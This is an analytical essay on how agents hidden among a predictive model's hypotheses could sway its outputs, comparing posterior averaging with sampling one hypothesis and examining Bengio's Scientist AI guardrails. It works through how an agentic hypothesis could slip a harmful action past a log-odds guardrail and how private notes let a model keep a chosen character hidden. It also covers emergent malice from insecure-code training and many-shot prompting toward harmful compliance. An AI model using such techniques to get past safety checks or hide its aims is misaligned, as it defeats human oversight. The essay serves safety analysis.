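# Sampling one hypothesis or averaging over many: how far each limits an agent inside a predictive model

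## How can a system that only predicts contain an agent?

A predictive model takes in data and estimates how probable each answer to a question is. Weather forecasting models do this, and so do language models, which predict the next word of a text. Some AI safety researchers would like the most capable AI systems to only predict. They worry about agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes they prefer. A very capable agent with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or resist shutdown. These researchers reason that a system that only reports probabilities avoids this danger because it doesn't prefer any outcome.

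A system that only predicts can contain an agent because it has to explain its data somehow, and some explanations have agents in them. Most of these are harmless. In a few, an agent decides what the data will be next and cares about what people do with the forecast. If the predictor gives such an explanation any weight, the agent in it has some influence over the predictor's answers, even though nobody built an agent and even if the explanation is false. The amount of influence depends on how the predictor turns its many explanations into one answer.

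### Weighing explanations

In the Bayesian account of prediction, a *hypothesis* is one complete explanation of the data, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Each hypothesis starts with a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. Its *likelihood* is the probability it assigns to the data that did arrive. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the *posterior*: the probabilities of the hypotheses once the data are in. For a hypothesis H and data D, this is Bayes' rule:

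P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

Here P(D), the rescaling factor, is the sum of P(H) × P(D | H) over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a town's water sensor reports "clean" or "dirty" once a day. The first four reports are "clean", and on day five the town will open or close its supply according to a predictor's forecast of the next report. The predictor has three hypotheses. The first is that the sensor is broken and reports at random. The second is that the sensor works and the water is good, so nine reports in ten are "clean". The third is that a saboteur is writing the reports. The saboteur knows the town follows the forecast and wants the supply closed on day five, and so plans to send "clean" four times, to pass for a working sensor, and then "dirty".

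| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of four "clean" reports | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "clean" on day five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| Working sensor | 0.49 | 0.6561 | 0.3215 | 0.886 | 0.9 |
| Saboteur | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.028 | 0 |

The probability of the saboteur hypothesis has risen from 1 percent to 2.8 percent, because a saboteur planning to send four "clean" reports was certain to send them, while even a working sensor had some chance of reporting "dirty". A "clean" report on day five would rule out the saboteur, but the town has to decide before then.

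*Averaging* means reporting the mean of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior (the posterior predictive). In the example, it gives 0.086 × 0.5 + 0.886 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0, or about 84 percent for "clean". *Sampling once* means drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and using it for every later answer. A predictor that samples once has a 2.8 percent chance of drawing the saboteur, in which case it forecasts "dirty" with certainty on day five and keeps giving the saboteur's answers after that.

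The usual safety argument for averaging concerns overconfidence rather than sabotage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that some action will do harm. A system that arbitrarily settles on the other explanation will confidently call the action safe, while a system that averages over both will include the possible harm in its estimate. Bengio's earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, argues that ordinary training is likely to settle on one explanation this way, since the training objective doesn't require the others. More data of the same kind may not fix this, because several causal explanations can agree on every passive observation, however many there are, and still disagree about what happens when somebody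 intervenes.

### The Scientist AI

One detailed proposal for a system that averages is the Scientist AI, which deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio is developing with colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero. Their 2025 paper divides agency into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency needs all three. Their design keeps the intelligence but aims to remove the goal-directedness and to limit the affordances to stating a probability.

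The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories of the data and weighs them by their posterior, using a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. An *inference machine* estimates the probability of a candidate answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Computing this average exactly is intractable. Even finding the probability that it is raining, given that the grass is wet, requires summing over every other way the grass could have got wet, such as sprinklers, and over everything else the question leaves unstated. A neural network therefore learns to approximate the average, largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as computing power grows, even without a matching growth in real-world data.

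*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model trained directly on their writing learns how agents pursue goals through language, along with whatever facts the writing contains. The paper proposes attaching each claim to its source. For example, Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but it is true that he wrote it, so the training data would state as fact only that he wrote it. The system would then have to infer whether the claim itself is true.

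*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a fuller mathematical treatment. It centres on a single Predictor, a network that estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. The Predictor can answer directly or average over a small set of explanatory statements that a companion network, the Explainer, proposes. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning no part of the training signal may reward the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world. It may still forecast those effects when asked.

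A *guardrail* is a component that acts on the probabilities, blocking an output or action when its estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns the statement a probability of 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause one of the harms its designers have listed, and compares this with the risk of withholding it. If the chance of harm after release is 30 percent, which is far too high for a toxin, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of the 55 percent.

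The same check can be used to screen the actions of an ordinary AI agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Predictor as a supervisor that forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed actions, such as deploying a software patch. The guardrail blocks an action when its estimated harm is above a threshold, so anything that can shift an estimate from just above the threshold to just below it can get an action through without taking any action itself.

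### Describing an agent, getting answers from one, and being one

Any predictor that does well on human data has to describe agents. A chess player's next move is hard to forecast without taking into account that the player wants to win. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their Predictor to model people's planning and deception as it would model any other part of the world. In the water example, the working-sensor hypothesis might include an engineer who flushes the pipes every Monday because she wants the water clean. Her work affects the reports, but she is part of what is being forecast and does not choose reports for the effect the forecast will have on the town.

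The saboteur hypothesis is an *agentic hypothesis*, meaning one in which something with a goal chooses the answers, and the goal depends on how people use those answers. Such a hypothesis can affect the forecast even if it is false. If the sensor is working, there is no saboteur, but the predictor still computes what a saboteur would send next and gives that 2.8 percent of the weight in its forecast.

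Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how something like the example's saboteur could arise without anyone writing it in. In the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with far more weight on the shorter ones. A short program can specify the laws of a simple universe, run it for a very long time, and read its output from a fixed place inside. Xu's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where the output might come from one particular cell at regular intervals. If beings with preferences arise in such a universe and extend their influence, they may end up controlling the place the program reads from. They could then reason that somebody, somewhere, is using programs like theirs to make predictions. They would have reason to reproduce the data faithfully for as long as that keeps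 their program under consideration, and to choose the remaining output to suit themselves.

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues discuss hypotheses that explain the data but also carry hidden goals, a concern for which they cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They expect the prior to penalise such hypotheses because they are longer, but say the threat needs more research.

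A different problem arises if the trained network itself pursues goals. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, and some of those weights could conceivably come to carry out their own search for outputs that serve some aim. AI safety researchers call this an inner optimizer. Such an agent would be part of the network that is supposed to compute the average over hypotheses. It could exist even if the true posterior contained no agentic hypothesis, and its influence would not depend on any hypothesis's share of the posterior. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns what training produces, so it bears mainly on this problem.

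An agentic hypothesis and an inner optimizer can look the same from the outside, since either could produce a suspiciously low estimate of harm. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues name both, along with approximation error, as possible sources of the same dangerous outputs. They argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, because updating on data gives it no stake in what happens next. They add that a posterior dominated by a malicious agent would make the guardrail more cautious, because it would assign a high probability to the harm the agent does.

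The second argument is convincing for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent at large in the world, but much less so for an agentic hypothesis, where the probability of harm is one of the answers the agent chooses. An agent that wants the guardrail to pass an action would choose a low probability. The posterior as a whole has no goals, but that doesn't help much if one of its hypotheses gives answers chosen by an agent that does.

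The claim under examination is that averaging limits agentic hypotheses to their *share* of the posterior. The share, written w, is their total posterior probability. The averaged forecast combines their predictions with the *honest remainder*, which is the average prediction of all the hypotheses that are not agentic. In the water example, w is 0.028 and the honest remainder is about 86 percent for "clean". The averaged forecast was 84 percent, so the saboteur shifted it by a little over two percentage points, which is unlikely to be enough to close a water supply.

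One objection is that w may not be small, because agentic hypotheses might be simple enough, and fit the data well enough, to hold a large part of the posterior. The other is that even a small w may be enough if the agents answer honestly almost everywhere and save their influence for the few predictions that important decisions depend on. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage by Christiano that already makes this second point.

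## What changes when a system commits to one sampled hypothesis?

For a single drawn answer, committing to one hypothesis changes nothing. Suppose the town in the water example wants just one word from its predictor, "clean" or "dirty". The predictor could draw one of the three hypotheses from the posterior and then draw a word from that hypothesis. Or it could compute the averaged forecast and draw a word from that. Both procedures give each answer the same probability:

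P(answer) = sum over H of P(H | D) × P(answer | H, D)

Whether the system samples one hypothesis or averages over many, it outputs "dirty" about 16 percent of the time. Roughly 9 of those percentage points come from the working sensor, 4 from the broken one and 3 from the saboteur. Someone who sees only the word can't tell which procedure produced it.

The procedures differ if the predictor reports a probability instead of a word. Suppose the town closes its supply whenever the forecast for "clean" falls below 50 percent. An averaging predictor reports 84 percent every time, so the supply stays open. If the predictor has instead sampled one hypothesis, the town closes the supply whenever it drew the saboteur, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues extend their argument against overconfidence to ambiguous safety rules, where averaging over the plausible readings still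 gives weight to a harm that only one of them implies.

Averaging protects the town only if the town uses the probability itself. If the town instead acts on one word sampled from the 84 percent forecast, it closes its supply about one time in six, usually because of ordinary uncertainty about the sensor.

### A hundred decisions

The procedures also differ in how the answers to separate questions relate to each other. Suppose the agentic share is 1 percent and there are 100 yes-or-no decisions, each of which depends on one answer. An answer counts as steered if the agentic hypothesis supplied it. Assume for now that the predictor never uses its own answers as evidence, so the share stays at 1 percent.

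| Procedure | Average number of steered answers | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling once | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A fresh draw for each decision | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 13 million | 10^-200 |

Both rows have the same average because each answer has a 1 percent chance of being steered under either procedure, and averages add up whether or not the events are independent. The first procedure concentrates the risk, while the second spreads it out.

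Whether it is worse to sample one hypothesis or draw a fresh one for each answer depends on what the agent needs. If each steered answer does a fixed amount of damage, the two procedures are equally bad on average. If the agent needs ten steered answers to carry out a plan, sampling once is more than 100,000 times as risky. But if one steered answer is enough, such as one that gets a dangerous action past a guardrail, fresh draws are about 63 times as risky as sampling once.

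Reporting the averaged probabilities avoids both gambles. If the agent has a 1 percent share of the average, it can move each reported probability by at most 0.01. For example, if the remaining, honest hypotheses together give "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the agent gives it 1, the system reports 0.307.

Averaging limits the size of each push the agent makes, but the agent can still coordinate its pushes. The agentic hypothesis contributes to all 100 reports and can push each one in the direction that suits its plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, and their Predictor keeps no memory between queries. That makes it harder for the system itself to pursue a goal, but an agentic hypothesis doesn't need the system's memory, because its plan is part of the hypothesis, which enters the average again at every query.

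### Why generated text settles on one hypothesis

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. If the model's predictions average over many hypotheses, this process amounts to sampling one hypothesis once rather than drawing afresh from the average for each token, because every drawn token becomes evidence about which hypothesis is right.

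Two tokens, x1 and x2, are enough to show why. Let P(H) be the posterior probability of hypothesis H before the model generates anything. The averaged prediction for the first token is

P(x1) = sum over H of P(H) × P(x1 | H)

Once the model has drawn x1 and added it to the text, Bayes' rule changes the weight of each hypothesis to

P(H | x1) = P(H) × P(x1 | H) / P(x1)

The averaged prediction for the second token uses these new weights:

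P(x2 | x1) = sum over H of P(H) × P(x1 | H) × P(x2 | H, x1) / P(x1)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token times the probability of each later token given the ones before it. Multiplying the first and third lines cancels P(x1) and leaves

P(x1, x2) = sum over H of P(H) × P(x1, x2 | H)

The right-hand side is the probability of getting these two tokens by drawing one hypothesis at the start and generating both tokens from it. The same cancellation happens with every further token, so the result holds for a text of any length.

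In the 100-decision example, suppose that the agentic hypothesis always answers "yes" and that the honest remainder gives "yes" a probability of one half each time. The predictor now draws each answer from the average and adds it to its evidence. The first answer is "yes" with probability 0.505. If it is "no", the agentic hypothesis is ruled out. If it is "yes", the agent's share rises from 1 percent to 1.98 percent. After ten "yes" answers in a row the share is 91 percent, and after twenty it is above 99.9 percent, so the agent determines nearly every later answer. The probability of twenty "yes" answers in a row is just over 1 percent, close to the agent's initial share.

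On average, the agent's share doesn't change. After one answer, it is either 1.98 percent or zero, and the probability-weighted mean is still 1 percent. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) proposes a related property as a mark of Bayesian prediction. The forecast for the next item in a series must match the forecast for an item several steps later, averaged over whatever the predictor might generate in between. A predictor can't learn about the world from its own guesses, but any particular set of guesses can make it much more confident in one hypothesis.

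*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) makes the same connection from the other direction, for data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If the model keeps generating forever, its predictions settle to a limit, and the paper treats this limit as the hidden parameter. The limit can vary between runs, and its spread across runs represents the model's uncertainty.

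Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, put this to practical use. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from a known mixture, in which a program first drew a hidden task, such as a coin's bias, and then generated a sequence from it. They then let a trained network generate 2,000 tokens with no prompt, and repeated this 5,000 times. They inferred a hidden task from the token frequencies in each run, and validated the method by comparing the distribution of these tasks with the known prior. Although the network drew only tokens and no coin was chosen beforehand, each run came to look like the output of one particular coin. The identity is exact only for an idealised network with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, which a real network approximates.

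The risk from an agentic hypothesis therefore depends on how people use the predictor, even when the predictor is the same. A model that gives all 100 answers in one conversation, sampling each one and reading it back, behaves as if it had sampled one hypothesis for all of them. If it answers each question in a new conversation, it behaves as if it had sampled a new hypothesis each time.

### How a language model settles into a character

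Something similar happens when a language model writes a story or plays an assistant. Its text has a *character*, a speaker with traits and aims whose words the model produces. An opening line such as "I never trusted the lighthouse keeper" could come from a detective, a frightened child or a liar, and the model's first predictions mix all of them. If the next sentence is about fingerprints, the child becomes unlikely. A page later, the predictions closely fit one speaker, although nobody chose that speaker.

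*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on a 2022 account of language models as simulators by a writer known as janus. It describes the model behind a chatbot as maintaining a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far and narrowing it as the dialogue goes on. The paper compares this to improvisational theatre, in which a performer finds out who the character is by playing the part.

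Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as their main illustration. One player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot that has only the text of the game to go on just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, until perhaps only a few are left. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to check this in a chat program that can regenerate responses. The player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer. Sometimes the program will name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

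By the chain rule, an ideal model's guessing games would be statistically indistinguishable from those of a player who picked an object at random and answered honestly. The difference shows only when a game is rewound to an earlier point and generated again. A system that drew one hypothesis at the start would still hold it after the rewind, whereas a system that settles on a hypothesis through its own text is bound only by the text that remains. If such a system's conversation has drifted towards a hostile character, regenerating from an early point could produce a different one.

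AI companies also try to choose the character in advance. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting a huge body of text, and that further training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. In the paper's formal statement, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. It raises the probability of characters who would have given the response in that example and lowers the probability of the others.

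Researchers found that a model trained to slip security flaws into code, in a narrow set of programming tasks, also expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. On this view, the training raised the probability of a malicious speaker, because such a speaker is more likely to write flawed code without being asked. The broad hostility didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this view, since writing it on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice.

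Training narrows the distribution of characters without reducing it to one. Chance and the content of a conversation still affect which Assistant appears. Someone who fills a prompt with invented examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests can make it agree to the next one. Marks and colleagues explain that the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything. They leave open whether a model might also contain a source of agency outside all its characters, which would be closer to an inner optimizer.

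### Do models keep a hidden choice fixed?

Several experiments have tested versions of the 20-questions claim. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a ten-question classroom version run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, the first answer established that the object was man-made. The next question was whether it was relatively small. The answer was yes, and the game ended at "lamp". Tufino then asked the size question 16 times with the same history and got "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. Continuing from a "no" led to an object with four wheels that carries people, and the game ended at "car". This is a single case, but it shows how one unlikely draw can change everything that follows.

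Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on 17 models. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, inserted a reply confirming that it had done so, and then asked whether it was a particular number. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model fixes a number before the question arrives and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less because they almost always said no to every number.

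Three models had totals close to 1: 0.98, 1.085 and 1.195. The total of 1.085 came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered yes to the number 7 in about 60 percent of trials. But its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so the figure near 1 looks like a coincidence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models don't commit to a number. The low totals support that, but they are also evidence against coherent averaging, and most of these models behaved as if they did neither. A predictor that averaged over ten honest players, each with a different number in mind, would say yes to each number with that number's posterior probability. Those probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a player with one fixed number, so the test can't distinguish the two.

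In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had two models pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, for instance whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed when none of the 60 listed objects fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. In 13.5 percent of trials, GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself. An ideal mixture over the listed objects would never fail this test, because it gives zero probability to any answer that rules out every remaining object.

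The researchers attribute the failures to the missing hidden choice, but their control experiment suggests a larger problem. When they told GPT-4o which object it had and how all the objects ranked, it still passed only 27.5 percent of trials. Most of the failures remained even when the model had no hidden choice to remember, because it made mistakes in simple comparisons over a long conversation.

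*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference between a fixed choice and repeated draws. In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows a four-letter word with "a" second and "e" last, and the secret could be "game" or "lake". If the next guess is "m", a player who picked "game" has to say yes and a player who picked "lake" has to say no. A model that sees only the public conversation sees the same text in both cases, so it has one set of probabilities for its reply and can't match both players. Baldelli and colleagues prove that no such model can guarantee answers that fit a fixed secret while the conversation still allows more than one. A single game can still be consistent, because each reply becomes part of the conversation and constrains later ones.

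Baldelli and colleagues copied the conversation after four turns and continued each copy separately. In one copy, the model had to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, it had to say whether the secret word was a particular one of five candidates, which included the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. The researchers ran this test 50 times for each combination of model, method and game, using four models with 20 billion to 235 billion parameters.

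When the models had only the public conversation, they passed between 2 and 12 percent of the Hangman runs. A model that drew a new answer in each copy would do about as well, passing about 8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8^4) if the five candidates were equally likely and the only possibilities. But the errors didn't always look like random draws. One model tended to reject every candidate, while a larger one often confirmed several.

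When the models could keep all their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed 82 to 98 percent of the Hangman runs. They did almost as well or better with a short private note that they rewrote every turn, passing 76 to 100 percent. A second game, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, was harder. One model passed only 16 percent of those runs even when it kept all its reasoning, so storing a choice doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly.

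Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated the remedy in a footnote, which describes a hidden monologue where the chatbot records its object. This also makes commitment harder to spot. The system can choose an object, or a character with its own aims, in its first private sentence and keep to that choice in every later answer while the visible text still fits many alternatives. Without private notes, any choice it had made would have to appear in the conversation, which a user can read and rewind.

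### Where characters and hypotheses differ

These experiments concern characters, which are distributions over text, whereas a hypothesis in a world model is a claim about the world. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between their design and a language model, which learns to model human language. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may state that France are the champions. A well-informed speaker in 2018 would say this, so the statement counts in favour of such a character. But it is false as a claim about the world in 2023, and evidence from that year would count against any hypothesis that implied it.

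The difference also affects whether a predictor should treat its own output as evidence. A language model's earlier sentences are evidence of which character is speaking, because the character is only what it says and would say. Settling into one character is therefore correct inference. But the town's predictor would be wrong to record a sampled "dirty" as a sensor reading, because the sample reveals nothing about the water. After enough such readings, it would commit to one hypothesis without evidence. A world model can safely use the same process to simulate a possible future, provided that it keeps the simulated readings out of its data. The labelling that Fornasiere and colleagues propose would help, because the word "dirty" would be recorded only as the predictor's output.

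A hostile character is not automatically an agentic hypothesis either. A villain in a novel wants things inside the story, and the lines the model writes for the villain need not depend on what readers do with the text. Some characters could qualify, such as a schemer who knows that its words reach a real user and chooses them for their effect. But the number of villains a model can portray is a poor guide to w in a predictor that models the world.

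Developers can also change the characters more freely than the hypotheses. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, and cite a 2026 experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to a better-behaved assistant. This works because no fact about the world settles which character the Assistant ought to be. Adding invented reports of honest sensors to the town's records would also lower the saboteur's share, but only by falsifying the records. To reduce the share honestly, the town would need a prior that gives saboteurs less weight, or observations that a saboteur would have been unlikely to produce.

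## How much can one hypothesis move an averaged answer?

In an averaged answer, the agentic hypotheses can move the probability of any statement by at most their share of the posterior. Take one statement, such as "tomorrow's report will be 'clean'". Let A be the probability that the agentic hypotheses give it, B the probability that the honest remainder gives it, and w the agentic share. The averaged report is

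P = (1 − w)B + wA

Subtracting B from both sides leaves

P − B = w(A − B)

A and B both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and P therefore differs from B by at most w. The agent gets the lowest possible report by giving the statement a probability of 0, and the highest by giving it a probability of 1:

(1 − w)B ≤ P ≤ (1 − w)B + w

If there are several agentic hypotheses, A is their weighted average, and they reach either end of this range only if each makes the most extreme possible prediction in the same direction.

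The limit doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is or how long it plans, because it contributes only the number A to the average. The limit also holds however complicated the statement is. For example, "at least three of the town's pumps will fail this month" counts as one statement, so the agent can move its probability by no more than w.

Statisticians have long used the same formula for a different problem. In robust statistics, which studies methods that tolerate some bad data, a known source supplies most of the data and an unknown source contaminates the rest, a fraction ε. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) describes this class of mixtures as well studied. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (Caprio, 2024) considers every distribution that such contamination could produce. The lowest probability any of them gives an event is 1 − ε times the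 original probability, unless the event was already certain. This is the lower end of the range above, and it holds whatever the contaminating source is.

### A harm is easier to invent than to hide

The range is always w wide, but a shift of one percentage point matters far more to a probability of one in a million than to a probability of 30 percent. For an agentic share of 1 percent, the limits are:

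| Honest remainder | Lowest averaged report | Highest averaged report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.99 in a million | about 1% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 99.9999% | about 99% | 99.9999% |

An agent with a small share of the weight can do little to hide a harm. If it has 1 percent of the weight and gives the harm a probability of 0, the averaged estimate falls by only 1 percent of its value, because the other hypotheses still give the honest probability. But the agent can greatly exaggerate a rare harm. If it gives a one-in-a-million harm a probability of 1, the estimate rises to about 1 percent, ten thousand times the honest figure. The last row of the table shows the same thing for the opposite statement, that the harm will not happen.

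The saboteur in the water example, with its 2.8 percent share, could exploit this. If the town had asked whether the water would kill somebody tomorrow, and the honest answer was one in a million, the saboteur could have raised the answer to about 2.8 percent, a risk at which most towns would shut off the water.

Bengio draws a similar contrast in his blog post on the Scientist AI, when discussing the errors a neural network might make in approximating the posterior. He worries less about the network including a wrong hypothesis than about it missing a correct one. A wrong hypothesis may predict a harm that isn't real and make the system reject a safe action, but the correct hypothesis is still included and predicts the real harms. A false agentic hypothesis is a wrong hypothesis of this kind, and by the formula it multiplies the correct warning by 1 − w. Its false alarms can still do harm,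 because an agent that wants a vaccine withheld or a water supply closed can achieve this by making the system too cautious.

The asymmetry also depends on the system using the estimate of harm directly. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues instead blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. The odds are the probability that harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio.

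Suppose an honest estimate puts the chance of harm at 1 percent if an answer is released and one in a million if it is withheld. Releasing it multiplies the odds of harm by about 10,000, so any sensible guardrail would block it. An agent with a 1 percent share of the weight in both estimates can give harm a probability of 0 if the answer is released and 1 if it is withheld. The estimated chance of harm from releasing the answer then falls from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, while the estimate for withholding it rises from one in a million to slightly over 1 percent. Releasing the answer now looks marginally safer than withholding it, so the guardrail lets it through.

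The agent has hidden a real harm by inventing a larger one on the other side of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues say that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, but an agentic hypothesis that contributes to the estimate can contradict that assumption. A second check on the probability of harm alone would help, because the agent can lower that probability by only 1% of its value.

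### How far the overconfidence argument supports the claim about agents

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue for averaging using a case with two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts harm. The argument doesn't involve agents. Suppose each explanation has a posterior of one half, and one puts the chance of harm at 80 percent and the other at 0. Averaging gives 40 percent, while a learner that settles on one explanation reports 80 percent or 0, depending on which it happened to find.

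Suppose the hypothesis that predicts no harm is agentic, and its agent is concealing the danger. The average is still 40 percent, because the reason for a prediction doesn't enter the calculation. To this extent, the overconfidence argument also applies to agents. As long as some honest hypotheses predict the harm, the agent can lower the average but can't bring it to zero.

But the argument compares averaging with only one alternative, and averaging is clearly better than another, maximum likelihood. This standard way to train probabilistic models looks for the hypothesis that gives the observed data the highest probability. In the water example that hypothesis is the saboteur, so a learner that chose among the three hypotheses this way would give the saboteur complete control of the forecast.

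A learner could instead use only the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which takes the prior into account. It would pick the working sensor, at 89 percent, and the saboteur would have no influence, whereas averaging gives the saboteur 2.8 percent of the forecast. Picking the most probable hypothesis therefore keeps the agent out entirely, unless the agentic hypothesis is itself the most probable. Averaging protects against that case, and also against overconfidence about everything else.

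The 2025 paper argues that the extra length of hypotheses with hidden goals counts against them. This is an argument that w is small, and it doesn't appeal to averaging. The limit derived above connects it to the argument from averaging, since a small w is reassuring only if a hypothesis with a small share also has a small influence on the answer.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues formalizes the concern about overconfidence as *epistemic caution*. For a chosen margin, say 2 percent, the Predictor fails if it reports a probability below 1 percent when the exact posterior puts it above 2 percent, or above 99 percent when the exact posterior puts it below 98 percent. The paper shows that such failures become rare with enough computation, provided that the Predictor's answers converge to the exact posterior on the questions people ask. This guarantee is useful against a badly trained network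 but does not protect against an agentic hypothesis. The Predictor is compared with the full posterior average, which already includes the agent's contribution, so a Predictor that perfectly reproduced a distorted average would pass.

### Expected values and running totals

The limit relies on A and B lying between 0 and 1. Many decisions depend on quantities that have no such ceiling, like profits or lives saved. An averaged estimate of such a quantity combines the hypotheses in the same way. If E(A) and E(B) are the values that the agentic hypotheses and the honest remainder expect, the average differs from the honest value by

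w × (E(A) − E(B))

When a system averages over hypotheses, an agent with a tiny share can still move the answer by predicting a huge value. Suppose the honest hypotheses together predict that an investment will return 50 dollars, and an agentic hypothesis with a share of one in a million predicts a billion. That prediction adds 1,000 dollars to the average, so the system reports an expected return of about 1,050 dollars, almost all of it from a hypothesis to which it assigns a tiny probability. A prediction of a trillion would add a million dollars.

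If the quantity must lie between 0 and M, the agent's influence is again limited, because it can shift the average by at most wM, where w is the weight of its hypothesis. That shift may still be large. Deaths in a disaster can't exceed the world's population of about 8 billion, but a one-in-a-million hypothesis in which everybody dies adds about 8,000 expected deaths.

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids this in its own answers because it only gives probabilities that statements are true. The problem can return when someone uses those probabilities to calculate an expected value. The statement "This investment will return a billion dollars" may get a probability of one in a million, which looks negligible and is well within the limit, but multiplying it by a billion dollars adds the same 1,000 dollars to the expected value.

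Adding up many answers has a similar effect. Suppose a town has 1,000 pumps and each has a 0.5 percent chance of failing this month, so the town should expect five failures. An agentic hypothesis with a 1 percent share of the average predicts that every pump will fail, while the other hypotheses give the correct chance. Each report rises by about one percentage point, to 1.495 percent, and no single report looks alarming. But the reports sum to almost 15 failures, about three times the correct figure, and a town that uses the sum to order spare pumps will buy about three times as many as it needs.

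The town would do better to ask one question about the total, such as whether more than ten pumps will fail. Whatever the agent answers, its 1 percent share can't move that probability by more than one percentage point. It can shift the sum by up to 10, because the sum is an expected value that can be as high as 1,000.

A question about the total effect of many answers is harder to use when each answer has its own effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a guardrail could pass many answers that are individually acceptable but harmful together. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 5 percent and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 130 times as high. This could happen even if the model used the exact posterior and contained no agent, so their safety argument needs a separate assumption that the total risk from the sequence of released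 answers stays acceptable.

One proposal is to divide a fixed risk budget among the answers or keep a running account of their risk, with the details left to future work. An agentic hypothesis makes the problem worse because it can understate the risk of only those answers that serve its plan. If harms are rare and the account records each risk directly, a hypothesis with a 1 percent share of the average can hide only about 1 percent of each risk. If the account instead records how much each risk differs from the risk of withholding the answer, the hypothesis can hide much more, as in the guardrail example.

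### When the question raises the agent's share

So far w has been a single number, fixed by the data before the question arrives. But questions usually come with context, such as a patient's symptoms, a description of a machine that needs repair, or a few pages of text to continue. If the predictor treats this context as evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of the hypotheses, including w, before answering. The updated value of w then limits the agent's influence.

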